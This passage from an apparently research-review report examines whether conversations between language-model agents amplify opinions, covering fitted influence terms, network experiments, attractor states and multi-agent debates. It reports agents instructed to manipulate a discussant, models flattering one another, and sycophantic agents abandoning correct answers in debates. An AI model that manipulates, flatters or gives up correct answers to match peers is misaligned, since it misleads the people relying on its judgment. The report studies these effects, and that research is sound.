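The first term is the pull of the partner's opinion, and the second is the pull of the model's own lean. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement. To separate this tendency from the lean, the researchers also asked about each statement in negated form, which reverses the lean but leaves the tendency unchanged. The last term is the pull of the first speaker's initial opinion, labeled "opening", and applies only to the agent that speaks second. All four pulls can weaken as the discussion goes on. The table gives their average strengths in the first exchange.

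| Model | Partner (*p*) | Lean (*l*) | Agreeing (*a*) | Opening (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

In all six models, the lean alone explained more of the changes than any other single term. The partner's pull was larger than the lean's in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, but those two models hardly changed their opinions. The absolute sizes of the pulls are puzzling because a strength of 0.03, taken literally, closes only 3% of a distance in the first exchange, yet the paper describes opinions as usually reaching their resting point after one round. Comparing the pulls is therefore safer than relying on any single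 value.

In these language models, speaking first seems to have been a disadvantage, at least at the start, although it was an advantage in the turn-taking equations. In the first exchange, the first speaker's current opinion is also its opening opinion, so both pulls act on the second speaker at once. By this report's calculation, they roughly cancel in Qwen, GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and add up to a slight push away in Llama. The first speaker, meanwhile, moved towards the second.

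The fitted equation has no term for amplification. If both agents hold the same opinion, the partner's pull is zero, so the fit attributes any further rise to something else. Even without feedback, two agents can end up more extreme than either began. On whether climate change is an important issue, the fitted leans of Llama, Qwen, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lie between 1.84 and 1.99. Two Qwen agents that both started at 1 would drift towards 1.85 even if neither read the other's messages.

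A model's lean in a discussion can differ from the opinion it gives when asked alone. Llama rated the statement that humans possess free will at 0.86 with nothing else in its input, but its fitted lean in the discussions was −1.99. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a conversation created an extreme view, but part of the difference may be an artefact. Llama's tendency to agree pulls its ratings towards +2, and the fit may have offset that with a very negative lean.

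Training can also change which way a model leans. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each level of opinion. The version trained on the most dismissive messages came to lean against treating climate change as important. The other models still leaned towards treating it as important, even when instructed to take the dismissive view.

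### Groups that return to their lean

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found an equally strong lean in larger groups. They placed 30 copies of a model in a simulated social network and had them post about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each agent had an assigned starting stance and saw a sample of its neighbours' posts before writing. A program scored every post from −1 to 1 by comparing it with one text in favour and one against. The researchers then tested which classical models of opinion dynamics could predict opinions in runs not used for fitting.

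DeGroot's averaging model and Friedkin and Johnsen's version with stubborn agents predicted about equally badly. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, shared by all agents, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. The pull helped in every case except Gemma 3 on climate change, where plain averaging already fitted well. The agents' starting stances had almost no lasting effect, with a weight of at most 0.04, although the prompts kept repeating them. On several topics, a version that ignored the neighbours predicted best.

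The runaway argument depends on a shared tilt growing. As with a pair, this happens only if the weights on an agent's own opinion and on its neighbours' total more than 1. In the nine fits, they total between 0.61 and 0.83. By this report's calculation, a group that has moved away from its lean moves at least halfway back within four time steps.

The fitting procedure capped the total at 1, so it could not have detected growth, but a group that amplified its opinions would probably have pushed the estimate up to that cap. Scoring errors may also exaggerate the return to the lean, because a post that scores unusually high by chance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the fit counts the drop as a return. Such errors would not explain why the lean improved predictions of the group's average so much.

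A lean can hold opinions in place only if the model has a prior opinion on the topic. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents discussed what kind of person Noah is, a fictional man chosen so that the models would have no prior opinion of him. The agents started with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative and talked for 20 rounds, and a program scored the sentiment of their messages. Plain averaging predicted their opinions with a total error of only 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.11 for Qwen2.5, but 1.10 for Mistral Large.

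Once a group has agreed, any rule that leaves a shared opinion unchanged will predict the remaining rounds, so the good fits are less impressive than they look. The individual weights also seem unreliable. When the five agents were different models, DeepSeek's weight on Qwen's opinion was 0.76 under DeGroot's rule and 0 under Friedkin and Johnsen's, though the prompts for the two rules differed slightly. Still, the contrast with vaccines and gun control makes sense. On a topic where the models don't lean either way, a shared opinion may neither grow nor fade, and a little amplification would then be enough to start a runaway.

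### Attractor states

An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that conversations keep settling into, whatever their topic. Ko and Geiping looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One side argued for a proposal and the other argued against it. The two sides were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The researchers converted each reply into numbers representing its meaning and style, and compared where the debates ended.

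Each model's self-play debates ended in a separate region, and the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the typical spread within its own. The regions also appeared when the agents had no sides to argue. When two different models were paired, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than their self-play endings. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

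The models' replies partly blended, but they also moved in directions that led towards neither model's usual ending, by about 0.8 times the distance between the two endings. A mixed conversation can therefore go somewhere that neither model goes by itself, though not necessarily somewhere more extreme.

Some habits spread from one model to another. Models used more flattery when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when paired with copies of themselves. If flattery from one model leads the other to flatter, the loop gain could rise during a conversation.

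Ko and Geiping also asked each agent to report its stance on a five-point scale after every turn. The runs without assigned sides are the most relevant to runaway amplification, because the instructions didn't keep the agents' stances apart or tell them to persuade. In these runs, the stances levelled off at values typical of each model, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku slightly below the midpoint, whereas a pair with a loop gain above 1 should have amplified any tilt it had. Ko and Geiping conclude that self-play does not consistently amplify stance. But they describe the results by model rather than by topic, so a rise on one topic could have cancelled a fall on another.

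When the agents were assigned sides to argue, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions, and GPT sometimes switched to the side it was supposed to oppose. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

The best-known attractor state is the "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in the model's 2025 system card. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. It is not clear that any belief escalated along with the theme and tone. Their summary includes no particular claim or measure of the copies' confidence, and the copies could have thanked each other more and more warmly without becoming surer of anything. Researchers could test this by choosing a claim that comes up in these conversations, such as that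 the copies are conscious, and asking each copy about it separately at several points.

The regularity of the pattern also suggests that feedback is only part of the explanation. A feedback loop with no bias of its own amplifies whatever bias is present, so different conversations should end in different places. If nine out of ten end in the same state, something in the model must set the direction, although feedback may still account for the intensity. DeepSeek-V3 may be an exception, since Ko and Geiping cite a study that found several distinct end states for it, which could be predicted from the opening conversation.

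### When the persuader moves too

In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates between two agents on whether climate change is mainly caused by human activity or natural processes, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The discussant had no assigned view, while the opponent had instructions to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral. In half of the debates, the opponent also had instructions to manipulate the discussant. Both agents rated their own opinion before the debate and after each of the 20 rounds, on a scale from 0 (strongest support for natural causes) to 6 (strongest support for human causes).

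The opponents changed their ratings by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.1 for the discussants they were supposed to influence. The instruction to manipulate made no consistent difference. The results depended heavily on which models took part.

| Discussant | Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
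| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

Two copies of Luna nearly reached agreement because the opponent gave up its assigned view. Luna moved towards human causes by about the same amount when its partner was Gemini, so the shift looks more like a return to its own leaning than a response to its partner. These debates could not have shown much amplification, because Luna discussants started at 5.91 on a scale that ends at 6.

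The gap widened in the mixed pairs. Gemini's support for human causes fell while Luna supported them, which is evidence against the assumption that each model's support rises with the other's. But a tendency to agree with statements, which Brockers and colleagues found in some models, could produce the same numbers. Half of the debates used the sentence "Human activity is the primary cause of climate change" and half used its opposite. Gemini discussants started at 4.72. If a long conversation made Gemini more inclined to agree with whatever sentence it had to rate, its score could rise by at most 1.3 points with the first wording but fall by up to 4.7 with the second. The average would then fall without any change in Gemini's view of the climate.

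The agents appeared to agree more in their messages than in their ratings. Discussants accepted their partner's argument in 90% of their replies, and opponents did so in 87%. By this report's calculation, acceptance was about as common in the mixed pairs, whose ratings moved apart. Siahkamari and colleagues kept a running score that moved one point towards the partner after each acceptance and one point away after each rejection. It matched the agents' own ratings only about a third of the time. A researcher who scored only the messages would have concluded that nearly all these models were converging.

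### Agreement that comes too early

Developers often have several models debate a question in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* defines sycophancy between agents as agreement so excessive that an agent neglects its task. In the experiments, teams of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. On common-sense questions, pairs without a judge scored 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points lower than the better member alone. When one member of a pair began with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, the pair failed to agree on the right answer in 80% to 86% of cases. In some of these cases, the two models continued to disagree rather than one giving in to the other.

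Debate did not always lower accuracy. Teams of three did about as well as their best member on common-sense questions, and gained 2.3 to 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. A team of three can outvote one mistaken member, which a pair cannot do.

Agents with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This probably overstates the link, because GPT-5-mini assigned the scores after reading the debates and was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. The researchers also varied sycophancy directly, using eight sets of instructions that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on common sense depending on the instructions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The largest difference in any team was 5.9 points. Sycophancy therefore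 reduces accuracy, but by less than the correlation suggests, and the best teams often included both a troublemaker and a peacemaker.

A debate shows each agent its partners' opinions and also gives it another chance to think, so a fair test has to separate the two effects. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debating teams of ten copies of a small model with copies that revised their answers alone and copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems. Agents in the debates adopted the majority's answer at rates of up to 85.5%, and conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. The debates were no more accurate than revising alone and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Final agreement within a team reached as much as 90%, which could easily mislead someone who took the ten copies for ten independent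 opinions.

In the title of a 2025 paper, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues dispute that sycophancy explains why models converge. Ko and Geiping summarise this work as showing that copies of a model converge through structured, asymmetric persuasion, in which logical fallacies play a measurable part. On this account, an agent gives way to some arguments and resists others, whereas a pure sycophant would give way to anything. A selective agent would therefore stop a runaway if it found the claim unconvincing. But the group's own evidence is mixed. Brockers and colleagues describe another of its 2025 papers as finding both sycophancy and a strong tendency to agree with a statement whether or not it had been negated.

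In a follow-up, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put the agents in networks and had them debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions converged more easily when agents often met others who disagreed with them, and separate camps could persist when agents mostly met their own side. The outcome also depended on which language model played the agents. An agent moves one step towards its partner if it accepts the partner's argument and one step away if it rejects it. Two agents who hold the same opinion do not move. Opinions can therefore become more extreme through rejection but never through mutual validation, so the design cannot test for a sycophantic runaway.

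### What remains of the runaway argument

For most pairs, the evidence supports the first premise, that each model's support rises with the other's. Opinions moved closer together in five of the six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, and most of the pulls Ko and Geiping measured were towards the partner. The exceptions involved Grok, whose opinions stayed apart, and the mixed pairs of Luna and Gemini.

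The second premise, that a small shared tilt grows, has little support. The stances in neutral self-play levelled off, and the fitted weights in networks imply that a shared departure from the lean shrinks. The best evidence for the premise comes from Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*. They told a model its previous yes-or-no answer and what share of its peers had answered differently, then asked again. The answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing little under low pressure, shifting sharply at a threshold, and levelling off above it. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority did.

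Near such a threshold, a small change in the group can produce a large change in the answers. Suppose all members of a large group follow Gemini's rule and see a fair sample of the others. A group split 60 to 40 would stay that way, but one split 80 to 20 would become unanimous. This kind of runaway increases the number of agents who hold a view, rather than how firmly each one holds it. In a pair, each agent has only one peer, so the share that disagrees is always 0% or 100%.

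None of these experiments shows two models starting on the same side and both ending more certain than either was at the start, while ruling out the models' own lean as the cause. Paranoia or extremity did rise in some earlier simulations between language models, but the instructions to at least one model could have caused it. A better test would start two copies of a model with a mild opinion on an unfamiliar claim and compare them with a copy that reconsiders alone for the same number of turns, as in the design by Bertalanič and Fortuna. Any extra certainty in the pair would then have to come from the exchange.

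The third premise, that nothing corrects the models, is false for topics such as vaccines and climate change, where training has given the models a strong lean. It may be true for new claims like Allan Brooks's. Researchers have mostly tested models in debates on familiar controversies, where runaway amplification is least likely.
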